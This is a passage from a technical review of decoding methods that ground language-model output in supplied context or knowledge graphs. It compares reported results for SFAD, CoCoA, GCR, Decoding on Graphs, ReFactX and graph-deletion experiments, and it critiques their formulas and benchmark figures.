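| Abrupt | 80.3 | 82.8 | 0% | 9.6% |
| Incremental | 79.0 | 83.8 | 0% | 5.2% |
| Gradual | 76.0 | 82.5 | 0% | 3.7% |

These are measures of text similarity, and neither baseline received the new names, so almost any way of supplying them might have helped. Putting the current names in the prompt would have been an obvious comparison. In the paper's example of a successful update, ODD drops the old plan name but writes "Talk + Net Packet" where the reference has "Talk + Net Pack", an error that would matter to a customer.

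### How strongly a model resists supplied facts

The less probability the model gives to a supplied fact, the larger the added score has to be. *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) measured this probability for Qwen3-14B on MQuAKE, a benchmark that tests whether edited facts carry through to multi-step questions. Even with the facts in its context, the model gave an average probability of only 18.73% to the tokens that the context supported.

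If one other token had all the remaining probability, a bonus of about 1.5 would make the supported token equally likely. The KL divergence of that change is 0.21, ten times the target in *Knowledge Infused Decoding* (KID), so KID's usual adjustment would rarely be enough. Because 18.73% is an average, many tokens may also have probabilities close to zero and would need much larger bonuses.

SFAD takes its signal from a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, rather than a graph. Chen and colleagues trained this model on about 36,000 examples to prefer answers that follow the supplied context. SFAD builds on speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model propose tokens that a large one accepts or rejects. Ordinary speculative decoding is designed to preserve the large model's distribution, and it left the probability of supported tokens almost unchanged, at 18.91%.

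SFAD changes the distribution only when the two models disagree and the small one is confident. It calculates a value called friction:

F = D × (1 − H/ln|V|)²

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' distributions, scaled from 0 to 1, and H is the small model's entropy. SFAD intervenes when F is at least 0.5. In one generated text, D was between 0.52 and 0.58 at several places where the models differed only in wording. The small model's confidence term was about 0.3 there, so F stayed below 0.2 and SFAD did not intervene. At one place where the models disagreed about a fact, D was 0.89 and the confidence term was 0.97, so F was 0.86.

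When SFAD intervenes, it raises the logit of each token that the small model scores higher than the large model does. The increase is half the difference at the threshold and approaches the whole difference as F rises. SFAD never lowers a logit, and it leaves a token's logit unchanged if the small model gives that token less than a tenth of the probability of its top token. Removing this cutoff barely changed faithfulness scores on a summarization test but lowered ROUGE-L from 16.3 to 14.8, because the method inserted the right names into ungrammatical sentences.

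This raised the average probability of supported tokens to 62.45%. On 200 other examples in which the context conflicted with the model's knowledge, the choice of threshold made a large difference:

| Friction threshold | Tokens changed | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.2% | 86.7 |
| 0.3 | 35.6% | 85.9 |
| 0.5 (default) | 22.4% | 85.2 |
| 0.7 | 12.1% | 62.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 41.8 |
| Never step in | 0% | 38.5 |

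More than three-quarters of tokens can therefore be left unchanged with little loss, which is encouraging for any method that intervenes at every token. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removed almost half of the improvement.

These figures all measure faithfulness to the context. If the context contains a false fact, a small model trained to follow the context will probably be confident in that fact, and SFAD will make the false answer more likely. The trigger could in principle use a knowledge graph instead of the small model, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

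### Setting the strength by confidence

Much of the other work on variable strength also uses supplied text instead of a graph, but its rules would work with a graph too, since they only require a second distribution. Some rules increase the adjustment when the supplied facts change the model's prediction. *AdaCAD* (2024), for example, sets the strength of CAD at each token to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distributions with and without the context, so the adjustment is close to zero where the context makes little difference.

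*Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) combines the model's normal distribution with one computed from the retrieved documents without the question. The weight on the documents rises with the divergence between the two distributions and with the retriever's relevance scores. In a sentence about a novelist's birth, the weight was 0.06 for "The" and 0.14 for "in", but 0.66 for "1947" and 0.64 for "Trieste". Atomic-fact precision on biographies was 71.2 with ordinary decoding, 81.2 with a fixed weight and 84.5 with the varying one. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the second distribution, even with a fixed weight. Computing that distribution doubled the time per token.

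Other rules push harder when the model is unsure. T.Y.S.S, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, mix the model's distribution with one that favours copying tokens from legal documents, and give the copying distribution this weight:

α = 1 − exp(−H/ln|V|)

In the running example, the entropy is 1.17 if all tokens other than the three cities count as one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, α is about 0.1. Canberra needs an α of one sixth to overtake Sydney, even if the copying distribution puts all its probability on Canberra. Dividing by ln|V| keeps α small even when the model's probability is split between a few cities. If the model gave Sydney 0.95 and Canberra 0.05, α would be only about 0.02, so the method corrects confident mistakes least.

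On five legal datasets, copying with a fixed weight raised Mistral 7B's correctness scores by 2.4 to 12.6 points. Setting the weight by confidence added another 0.3 to 3.2 points. *HAVE* (2025) uses the same entropy ratio but multiplies it by an adjustable constant, which can make up for the ratio's small size.

*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) uses both disagreement and confidence to set the context's weight. According to the paper, a confident context and a strong conflict should both raise this weight, but the printed formula lowers it as the conflict grows. For example, if the context's best token leads the next by 0.9, raising the combined conflict signal from 1 to 3 cuts the weight from 0.18 to 0.03. The formula also keeps the weight below one half whenever the signal is positive. As with GRAD, the code probably differs from the printed formula.

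The results for CoCoA conflict as well. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised exact matches from 44.6% to 49.3%. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that it lowered them from 31.6% to 22.2%. They take CoCoA's weight to be the published formula plus a constant, so the two groups may have tested different versions.

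Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when the context is wrong and the model would have been right without it. CAD, AdaCAD, CoCoA and a fourth contrastive method all scored below 3.5% on four models. Greedy decoding with the same false context scored only 1.0% to 5.3%, so most of the drop came from the context itself. In one example, the model is asked for the capital of France and given a passage that names Lyon. It answers "Paris" without the passage, but "Lyon" with it under greedy decoding and all four contrastive methods.

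Their own rule compares the highest probability with the context to the highest without it, and shifts the output towards the distribution with the higher value. With the false context, this raised accuracy to between 15.8% and 33.3%, and it mostly preserved accuracy when the context was right. This was much better than the alternatives but still poor, since Llama 3 8B answered 92% of these questions correctly without any context and 33% with the rule and the false context. Confidence is a weak guide because a plainly worded false passage can make a model just as confident as a true one. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures confidence separately for each retrieved document, which could help when the documents disagree, but a single false document that makes the model confident would pose the same problem.

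## Allowing only tokens that spell out paths in a knowledge graph

A mask removes the need to decide how much weight to give the graph. Under a mask, a model cannot write a false fact unless the graph contains it. Graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), Decoding on Graphs and ReFactX all work this way, but they lift the mask before the model writes its answer, so they guarantee that the facts come from the graph but not that the answer does. When researchers compared the same model with and without a mask, the mask often changed accuracy less than the model's training or the contents of its prompt did.

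### How GCR writes a path

GCR uses two models. The first, which I will call the path writer, is a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters that Luo and colleagues trained further for this task. It receives the question and the names of the entities in it, writes a path under the mask, and then writes an answer without the mask. For a question q, a path w and an answer a, the probability is:

P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) × Π_i P(w_i | q, w_1 … w_{i−1}) C(w_i)

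C(w_i) is 1 if the token continues a stored path and 0 if it does not.

With the two Australian triples in the trie, the path has to start with "Australia". The model's only choice is then between "capital" and "largest city", because after "capital" the trie allows only "Canberra". A model that would otherwise have answered "Sydney" can still get the question right if it picks the relation "capital". The mask makes the model choose a relation instead of a city, which is usually much easier because the question tends to name the relation.

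The formula never rescales the probabilities after masking, which is what beam search needs to rank paths properly.

GCR runs ten beams at once to produce ten paths, each with a proposed answer. A second model, either ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, reads all ten in one prompt and writes the final answer. This model's output is unconstrained, so it can discard paths that look irrelevant, combine several, or ignore them all and answer from memory.

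Luo and colleagues built the path writer's training examples from the roughly 30,000 training questions in WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ). For each question, they found the shortest paths in Freebase between an entity in the question and the correct answer, which gave about 210,000 examples of a question, a path and an answer. Training took 14.5 hours on two data-centre GPUs. GCR therefore changes the weights of the path writer but not those of the second model.

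### Scores on WebQSP and CWQ

The table compares GCR with language models that use no graph and with other systems that use one. RoG trains a model to plan a sequence of relations and then retrieves matching paths. GNN-RAG retrieves paths with a graph neural network, and its "+RA" version adds RoG's paths. In ToG, a language model searches the graph step by step.

| System | WebQSP Hit | WebQSP F1 | CWQ Hit | CWQ F1 |
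|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 55.5 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 22.4 |
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| ChatGPT, most consistent of several answers | 83.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 48.1 |
| ToG with GPT-4 | 82.6 | – | 68.5 | – |
| RoG | 85.7 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| GNN-RAG+RA | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| GCR with ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| GCR with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |

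GCR adds 33 points to ChatGPT's Hit score on WebQSP and 38 on CWQ. Its lead over other systems that use the graph is much smaller. GCR's best Hit score beats the best earlier one by 1.9 points on WebQSP and by 6.3 on CWQ, where EffiQA had reached 69.5. Its best F1 score beats GNN-RAG+RA's by 0.6 points on WebQSP and 1.3 on CWQ, though GCR with ChatGPT is slightly behind on WebQSP.

Luo and colleagues copied many of the baseline scores from the original papers, so the systems do not all use the same language model. The fairest baseline for the version of GCR that uses GPT-4o-mini would have been GPT-4o-mini without a graph, but I left out that row because it has the same two scores on both benchmarks, almost certainly a copying error.

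GCR took 3.6 seconds per question on one Nvidia A100 GPU, compared with 1.5 for GNN-RAG, 2.6 for RoG and 16.1 for ToG. Its time rose from 1.4 seconds with one beam to 7.8 with twenty. Hit and recall kept rising up to twenty beams, but F1 peaked at ten because the extra paths were mostly noise.

GCR handled questions with several correct answers well up to a point, though theory gave some reason to worry that beam search would lose some of those answers. On WebQSP, its F1 was 71.3 for questions with one answer, 83.5 for those with five to nine, and 63.2 for those with ten or more. Ten beams that each end in one answer can give at most ten answers. Long paths were a bigger weakness. On CWQ, F1 was 62.4 for two-hop questions and 43.8 for questions of three or more hops. The trie stops at two hops, so GCR must have reached some of the longer answers from another entity in the question or from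 knowledge already stored in the two models.

### Most of the accuracy comes from training

Luo and colleagues kept the mask and ChatGPT in place on WebQSP and changed only the path writer:

| Path writer | Preparation | Hit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 28.25 | 10.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | examples in the prompt | 33.24 | 11.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 38.53 | 12.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | examples in the prompt | 41.13 | 13.14 |
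| Qwen2 0.5B | trained on paths | 87.48 | 60.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | trained on paths | 92.74 | 73.14 |

(The 92.6 in the main results matches the row for another trained writer, Llama 2 7B, so the two tables may not describe the same run.)

A trained model with half a billion parameters beats an untrained one 140 times its size by more than 45 points. The most striking result is in the first row, where ten paths from an untrained model cut ChatGPT's score to half of the 59.3 it got on this benchmark with no paths, even though every path exists in Freebase. An untrained model hasn't learned how Freebase words its relations, so at many steps the mask probably removes the token it ranks highest and leaves it to pick the most probable of the rest. The resulting path is true but about something else, and ChatGPT seems to have relied on it.

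Two more experiments tested whether GCR needs both models. When ChatGPT received every two-hop path instead of the ten chosen by the path-writing model, F1 fell from 73.2 to 52.9 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 37.5 on CWQ. When the path-writing model's own answers were used as the final answers, F1 fell to 57.0 on WebQSP and 39.4 on CWQ. On CWQ, that model's recall was 64.3, close to the full system's 66.6, but its precision was only 32.8, compared with 61.1. The second model therefore contributes mainly by removing wrong answers.

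The remaining experiment removed the mask and kept the trained writer. On WebQSP, both the share of correct answers and the share of those answers with a real path fell clearly. On CWQ, accuracy hardly changed, but the share with a real path fell from 100% to the 48.1% mentioned earlier. I think this is good evidence that training had already taught the writer to give the right kind of answer, and that on the harder benchmark the mask mostly corrected the justification. In the JaMarcus Russell example, the correct answer can't have come from the path, which led to Tampa.

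The mask did sometimes correct the answer. When asked about Niall Ferguson's wife, the model without the mask invented a child, assigned the child a mother, and named her as the wife. With the mask, it had to use a child listed in Freebase, which led it to Ayaan Hirsi Ali.

### What "zero hallucination" means

Luo and colleagues describe GCR as reasoning with zero hallucination, by which they mean that every path the model writes exists in the knowledge graph. A trie guarantees this by construction. The definition doesn't cover the answer that follows the path, the second model's final answer, or whether the path is relevant to the question.

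The GCR paper's own failure cases show that an answer can be wrong even when its path exists in the graph. For a question about which electorate Anna Bligh represented, GCR generated a path from Bligh through one of her offices to Queensland and gave "Queensland" as the answer, but the correct answer is the electoral district of South Brisbane. For a question about who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap *Coronation Street*, it gave "Ken Barlow", because the graph had no triple for the actor, William Roache. Neither case counts as a hallucination, because the paths are real. GCR with ChatGPT missed 27% of the CWQ questions, and those wrong answers also came with real paths.

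The 100% faithfulness figure also covers only the questions that GCR answered correctly. Luo and colleagues had a language model rate the paths' logical coherence from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. They acknowledge that graphs have gaps and errors, and that GCR can't detect an error without outside evidence.

### Other question sets

The trie is separate from the model, so GCR can in principle switch to a new graph without more training. Luo and colleagues tested the same path writer on 100 questions from each of three other datasets. FreebaseQA contains trivia questions, CSQA has common-sense questions with five answer options, and MedQA has medical exam questions with four. For CSQA they used ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts, and for MedQA they used a small medical graph of about 50,000 triples.

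| Second model | FreebaseQA | CSQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 85 | 79 | 64 |
| ChatGPT with GCR | 92 | 85 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 89 | 91 | 75 |
| GPT-4o-mini with GCR | 94 | 94 | 79 |

GCR does better in all six comparisons, which is encouraging, but its gains are only two to seven questions out of 100, and most could individually be due to chance. Only CSQA and MedQA test transfer to another graph, because the path-writing model had already been trained on Freebase, the graph behind FreebaseQA. The experiments also don't include a version without the mask, so the gains may come from giving the second model some relevant facts to read.

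### Decoding on Graphs: a chain that grows as the model writes

Li and colleagues' system, published at the ACL conference in 2025, uses a single model with its original weights. The prompt contains the question, the graph for it and three worked examples. The model writes one triple under the mask, comments on it without the mask, and then either starts another triple or gives its answer.

The mask enforces what Li and colleagues call a well-formed chain, which has two properties:

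1. Every triple in it exists in the graph.
2. At least one of the two entities in each triple already occurs in the question or in an earlier triple.

The allowed set therefore grows with the chain. A new triple does not have to continue from the last one, so the chain can branch. A question about which of two directors was born first needs branching, because each director requires a separate chain of facts. The known entity can also be the object of the new triple. The model then has to write the unknown subject first, which is feasible here because the whole graph is in the prompt.

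One beam search produces several candidate triples for the next step, and another keeps one to three whole chains, ranked by the summed log-probabilities of their triples.

This comparison of the same model with and without the mask is cleaner than GCR's because the prompt is identical. The scores below are the percentage of questions where the model's first answer was correct. "No chain" means the model saw the graph and answered directly.

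| Model | Benchmark | No chain | Chain, no mask | Chain, mask | Mask and three beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WebQSP | 87.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| | CWQ | 67.1 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54.6 | 80.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | WebQSP | 85.0 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| | CWQ | 60.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 58.9 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WebQSP | 88.7 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
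| | CWQ | 67.4 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

The mask helped in all nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. The smallest gain is about seven questions out of 1,542 and means little, but the gains of two to three points on 2WikiMultiHopQA were measured on almost 7,000 questions and are surely real. Beam search with three beams raised scores by as much as another 3.3 points. Li and colleagues give no beam-search score for unmasked chains, so some of that increase may come from beam search in general.

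These gains are modest compared with the gain from writing the facts out. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where every question needs several facts, writing out a chain of facts without the mask scored 21 to 29 points higher than answering directly, and the mask added another two or three points.

Untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 28 on WebQSP as GCR's path writer and 91 in Li and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used slightly different questions, and Li and colleagues had removed those whose graph lacked the answer, but that can't explain a 63-point gap. The prompt probably explains it. Li and colleagues' prompt included the relations, so the model could copy them, and it scored 87.6 from the prompt alone, without a chain or a mask. In GCR, the untrained model had to guess which names the trie would accept.

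2WikiMultiHopQA includes a reference chain of facts for some questions, which allows a closer look at the errors. Without the mask, between 11% and 20% of the triples that the models wrote broke one of the two rules. With it, none did. The overlap with the reference triples, measured as F1, rose by 0.7 to 13 points, but only to between 69 and 80. For Llama and Qwen, the gain was largest on questions of more than two hops. The remaining errors are mostly like the Anna Bligh one, where the model writes a real triple that isn't the one the question needs, and a mask can't prevent them.

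A better graph helped more than the mask did. When Li and colleagues replaced their own graphs with the smaller ones that GNN-RAG's retriever selects, two-beam scores on CWQ rose from 72.6–76.1 to 80.1–84.7, though scores on WebQSP fell slightly. When the prompt included only the triples that the mask currently allowed, Qwen lost five to seven points on all three benchmarks, while Gemma lost 0.3 to 1.4. Including more distant facts in the prompt probably helps a model choose its first step.

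### ReFactX: looking facts up in the middle of reasoning

ReFactX, by Pozzi and colleagues, uses a prefix tree of 800 million Wikidata facts and puts no graph in the prompt. When the model writes "Fact:", a mask allows only tokens that continue a fact in the tree. The tree covers so many facts that the mask rules out little at the start of one. It mainly constrains the model after an entity has been named, when it allows only what Wikidata holds about that entity.

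The prompt gives two worked examples and tells the model to plan its reasoning, collect facts, and answer only from those facts. If it finds nothing useful, it should reply "I don't know", and after about ten useless facts it should stop and answer with what it has. When the question is whether something happened, the prompt lets the model assume it did not if it finds no proof. This looks risky because the model would then answer with a confident "no" when the fact is simply missing from Wikidata.

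Pozzi and colleagues ran four models with and without the tree, using the same prompt and settings. Without the tree, a model writes its own "facts" from memory. They used 200 questions each from WebQSP, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Mintaka (varied trivia questions), plus 278 questions about a private company graph at a central bank. Another language model judged the answers. The table shows results for the largest Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, as percentages of all questions. I calculated the last two columns from the paper's reported accuracy and precision.

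| Benchmark | Decoding | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | no mask | 82.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| | ReFactX | 56.0 | 5.0 | 39.0 |
| WebQSP | no mask | 80.5 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| | ReFactX | 63.5 | 11.0 | 25.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | no mask | 56.5 | 35.5 | 8.0 |
| | ReFactX | 81.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Bank | no mask | 18.3 | 61.2 | 20.5 |
| | ReFactX | 42.8 | 42.8 | 14.4 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, constrained decoding raised the model's share of correct answers by 24.5 percentage points and cut its wrong answers to less than a sixth of their previous number. Qwen2.5 72B improved even more, from 45.0% correct to 92.5%. On Mintaka and WebQSP, wrong answers fell too, but correct answers fell by more. On Mintaka, the model gave 26 fewer correct answers and 11 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm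 as a correct one does good.

Accuracy rose for all four models on 2WikiMultiHopQA and on the bank questions, and fell for all four on Mintaka and WebQSP. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the models already know most of the answers in the last two datasets. The prompt tells a model to decline when it finds no supporting fact, so after a failed lookup it declines a question that it could often have answered from memory.

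Precision, the share of the given answers that were correct, rose in all 16 comparisons when a judge scored the answers, and in 14 under exact string matching. The two exceptions were both on Mintaka. Exact matching rejects a correct date written in another format, and it lowers Llama's precision on WebQSP from 63.5% to 17.0%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. ReFactX with Llama correctly answered three of about 20 Mintaka questions with superlatives ("which team has won the most") and 14 of 19 multi-hop questions. On the bank data, accuracy on counting questions was below 10%, while precision on yes/no questions reached 85% with Qwen2.5 72B. Looking up one fact at a time works better for questions that need one or two facts than for questions that need a complete list.

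The tests of ReFactX and Decoding on Graphs share one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and two benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and WebQSP. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model scored 73.0 with ReFactX and 84.2 with Decoding on Graphs. The second figure has every advantage, since each question came with a small graph that was certain to contain the answer, so I would call ReFactX's result the more impressive of the two. ReFactX is much weaker on WebQSP, where the same model scored 55.5 against 92.7. (The scoring differed as well, with a language model as judge in one case and exact matching in the other.)

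The lookups added 1.3% to the time a small model took to generate 4,000 tokens, raising it from 300.1 to 303.9 seconds. But that test ran on an old, slow chip. The extra time was about one millisecond per token, which would be closer to 10% for a system that writes 100 tokens a second.

### Choosing the paths by type or by calibrated score

Several newer methods change which paths the model can use. In *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, a survey of the field, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three checks that are easily confused. A method can check that a path exists in the graph, that it ends in the right type of entity, or that a set of paths has a known statistical chance of containing the answer. They add that a path's fit with the question is a separate requirement.

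GCR and Decoding on Graphs make only the first check. *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the second. Its system, OPI, uses an ontology, a summary of the graph that records which type of entity each relation starts from and which type it leads to. A trained language model predicts the type of the answer from the question, for example a language or a person. OPI then allows only relations that can end in that type as the last hop.

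This cuts the search at the last hop, where it grows fastest. In the earlier example, 50 neighbours per entity gave 125,000 three-hop paths. If only two triples at each second-hop entity can lead to the right type, 5,000 remain, though all these numbers are invented. Shan and colleagues report that OPI beat the best earlier Hit scores by 4.6 points on WebQSP and 8.9 on CWQ, and the best earlier F1 scores by 5.0 and 3.3. Those gains are for the whole system, which includes a loop where one model proposes an answer and another criticises it against the retrieved paths.

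The loop is there because a wrong path can end in an answer of the right type. Sydney and Canberra are both cities, so a type check would pass the paths to both. In Shan and colleagues' example, several paths lead from a person to a language, but only one fits the question, which is about the official language of the country where the person was born. Predicting the wrong type does more damage, because it can remove the correct path before any model processes it, while a larger trie keeps that path available.

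Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the third check in *Conformal Path Reasoning*. They keep as many paths as a statistical guarantee requires, instead of always keeping ten. Their method uses conformal prediction, which turns scores into a set of answers with a known error rate. It needs a calibration set of questions with known answers that were not used in training. The method records the correct answer's score for each of these questions, with lower scores being better. With n calibration questions and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest. For 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th score. For a new question, the method keeps every answer that scores no worse than the threshold. With a 10% error rate, the set will contain a correct answer at least 90% of the time.

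The guarantee holds only if the new questions and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Earlier work applied a threshold at every hop, which breaks exchangeability because what the first threshold keeps determines what the second one can score. Per-hop thresholds also let an early mistake rule out the answer. For the question "Where did the director of Inception study?", if the first hop drops Christopher Nolan, no later step can reach the correct university. Lin and colleagues instead score whole paths and set one threshold across questions.

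A set of answers is useful only if it is small. A set containing both Sydney and Canberra meets the guarantee, but so would a list of every city in Australia. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a small network to separate correct paths from those that start correctly and then go wrong. Its inputs include how well a path's relations match the question and how often each relation led to a correct answer during training. On average, their sets contained the answer 45% more often than those of earlier conformal methods and were 52% smaller.

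OPI and the conformal method select paths for a model or a user to read rather than masking tokens, although a trie could just as well store the selected paths. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it can hold overall while failing for a difficult subgroup. It is also limited by what the graph contains. If the graph lacks the answers to 15% of the questions, no choice of paths will include the answer 90% of the time.

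## Missing, outdated and wrong facts in the graph

A decoder that relies on a knowledge graph can make errors when the graph is missing a fact or contains one that is outdated or was never true. Masking is the most vulnerable method because it prevents the model from writing anything the graph leaves out. Li and Song prove that no strict rule can avoid the problem of missing facts. Several groups have deleted facts from graphs to measure how far accuracy falls, but almost all of them tested systems that put graph facts in the prompt or let a model search the graph, so the evidence on masked decoders is indirect.

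### Two worlds with the same graph

Li and Song use a CWQ question that asks when the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won baseball's World Series. Answering it requires knowing that Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants and that the Giants last won in 2014. A system might retrieve the first fact but miss the second.

The retrieved graph is the same whether the Giants last won in 2014 or in a different year, because it holds only the mascot fact. A rule that decides from the question, the graph and the proposed answer must therefore make the same decision about 2014 in both cases, so it will either accept 2014 when it is false or reject it when it is true.

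Choosing at random does not help, because the rule would have to accept 2014 with certainty in one world and reject it with certainty in the other, but its probability of accepting it is the same in both. A better search of the same retrieved graph doesn't help either, because the missing fact isn't in it.

The theorem shows that some errors are unavoidable, but not how many. It also applies to soft reweighting, because the same model with the same graph gives 2014 the same probability in both worlds. But in practice the model's training text came from the actual world, so a high probability for 2014 is some evidence that the date is correct. A soft method can use that evidence, while a mask discards it for every claim missing from the graph.

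### How often the right path survives

A mask's losses depend on coverage, which Li and Song define as the chance that the retrieved graph contains at least one complete path to the correct answer. The mask cannot keep a correct path more often than that. If the answer needs two facts and the system independently retrieves each with probability 0.9, the limit is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It falls to 0.73 for three facts and 0.66 for four.

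A second, separate path of two facts would raise coverage to 1 − 0.19², or 0.96, if the two paths failed independently. But real failures tend to occur together. If the entity linker picks the wrong team, for example, the system misses every fact about the right one. In the extreme case where the system retrieves either everything or nothing, and succeeds 90% of the time, coverage is 0.9 however many facts or alternative paths there are.

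GCR, Decoding on Graphs and ReFactX constrain the path but leave the final answer unmasked, so the model can still write "2014" from memory. However, it first has to write some other fact about the Giants, which may mislead it.

The scores for Decoding on Graphs leave out questions whose graph lacked the answer, so they apply only when coverage is close to perfect. The sizes of the test sets suggest that about a quarter of the CWQ questions were left out. If Llama 3.1 8B had got all of those wrong, its score would be about 56 instead of 76.2.

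### When a mask is still justified

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) notes that a constraint reduces accuracy to zero if it excludes the correct answer and makes accuracy perfect if it allows only the correct answer. A mask is therefore reasonable when someone can confirm that its list of allowed answers is reliable.

With a certified complete list of World Series winners, for example, the two worlds would no longer produce the same graph, and the absence of a Giants win in 2014 would show that they didn't win that year. Li and Song accept strict rules when the graph is complete for the relevant entities, relations and period, or when the system can check claims against an outside authority. A shop's current catalogue or the official list of a country's provinces could qualify, but a general graph's list of a person's children or past employers usually would not. Strict rules also suit constraints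 unrelated to truth, such as the syntax of a programming language.

### A finite penalty for unsupported claims

Li and Song's alternative starts by sorting claims into four groups. The graph may support a claim, contradict it, do neither, or have no relation that could express it. A strict rule treats a lack of support as if it were a contradiction. They instead give each candidate the lower of two costs, the cost of its best path in the graph and a fixed cost κ for having no support:

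E(v) = min(E_path(v), κ)

Without κ, a candidate with no path in the graph would get an infinite penalty. A finite κ makes it less likely but still possible. Claims that the graph contradicts should get a penalty larger than κ, and κ should be higher when the graph is more complete.

Suppose the graph lists the Giants' 2012 title but is missing their 2014 one, and the model gives 2014 a probability of 0.90 and 2012 a probability of 0.05 (the numbers are invented). If 2012 gets no penalty, the log-odds formula keeps 2014 ahead as long as its penalty, λκ, is below ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. But if the model is wrong by the same margin and the graph supports the right year, correcting the model takes a penalty above 2.89. No single setting gets both cases right, so the builder needs some idea of how complete the graph is.

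Li and Song also prove that the soft method ranks the correct answer first at least as often as the graph contains that answer's full path, provided the penalty is large enough to overturn the model's preference whenever the path is present. In the two-fact example, this rate is at least 0.81 for soft reweighting and at most 0.81 for masking. However, a penalty that large will often reject a correct answer when its path is missing and the graph supports a wrong answer.

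Keeping a candidate possible does not show that it is true. When the best candidate has no support, Li and Song recommend searching again, verifying the claim, declining to answer, or labeling the answer as unverified. A system could decline to answer unless the answer's support score passes a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 would limit wrong answers to at most 10% only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. A measure of fit with a graph can't be assumed to be calibrated until someone tests it on questions with known answers. Li and Song ran no experiments, so they don't show how well any of this works or how to choose κ.

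### What happens when researchers delete facts

Most experiments delete triples from Freebase and then ask the usual WebQSP and CWQ questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested RoG, ToG and G-Retriever in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*. G-Retriever turns part of the graph into a soft prompt, a set of vectors that the model receives along with the text. The researchers deleted either random triples or one triple from one of the shortest paths between the question's entity and the answer. The table gives accuracy on WebQSP, measured as the average share of a question's correct answers that appeared in the output.

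| System | Full graph | 20% of triples deleted | One path triple deleted | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| ToG | 44.2 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| G-Retriever | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |

Deleting a fifth of the graph reduced RoG's accuracy by only 6%, so other paths or the model's memory must have filled many of the gaps. Removing one important triple did more damage. All three systems still did better with a damaged graph than with none, but their language models were fairly weak on their own.

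In one case, the researchers deleted the fact that Justin Bieber's nationality is Canadian and asked which country he was born in. The graph still had a path from Bieber to his birthplace, London, and from there to Canada. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario". A mask built from a two-hop trie like GCR's would not rule out RoG's mistake, because the trie would contain the shorter path to London as well as the path to Canada.

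Deleting triples can make a question unanswerable, in which case a lower score reveals little about how well the system reasons. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, therefore deleted only facts that a rule could recover from the rest of the graph. One such rule infers that a child's father and uncle are brothers. Scores still fell in most cases, though generally less for systems trained on the task. The researchers also replaced entity names with random numbers to stop models from using memorized facts. Restoring the names raised scores considerably, which suggests that memorization accounts for part of the accuracy usually credited to graphs.

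Some of these inferences are weak, however. A rule could qualify even if the graph contained its conclusion for only 30% of the cases it covered. Under one rule, the budget of the film *Annie Hall* is inferred to be in dollars because the film's country contains New York, whose economic output the graph gives in dollars.

### Stronger models gain less from a damaged graph

El Khatib and Difallah (2026) included much stronger language models in *Explore-over-Graph*. Following *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), they deleted a random 40% of the triples on the path to each answer. ToG has the language model follow the triples that remain. Their own system, XoG, also guesses missing ones. It represents entities and relations as vectors, ranks the entities most likely to complete a triple, and has the language model choose among them. The table shows the percentage of predicted answers that were correct.

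| Benchmark | Model | No graph | ToG, full graph | ToG, 40% deleted | XoG, full graph | XoG, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
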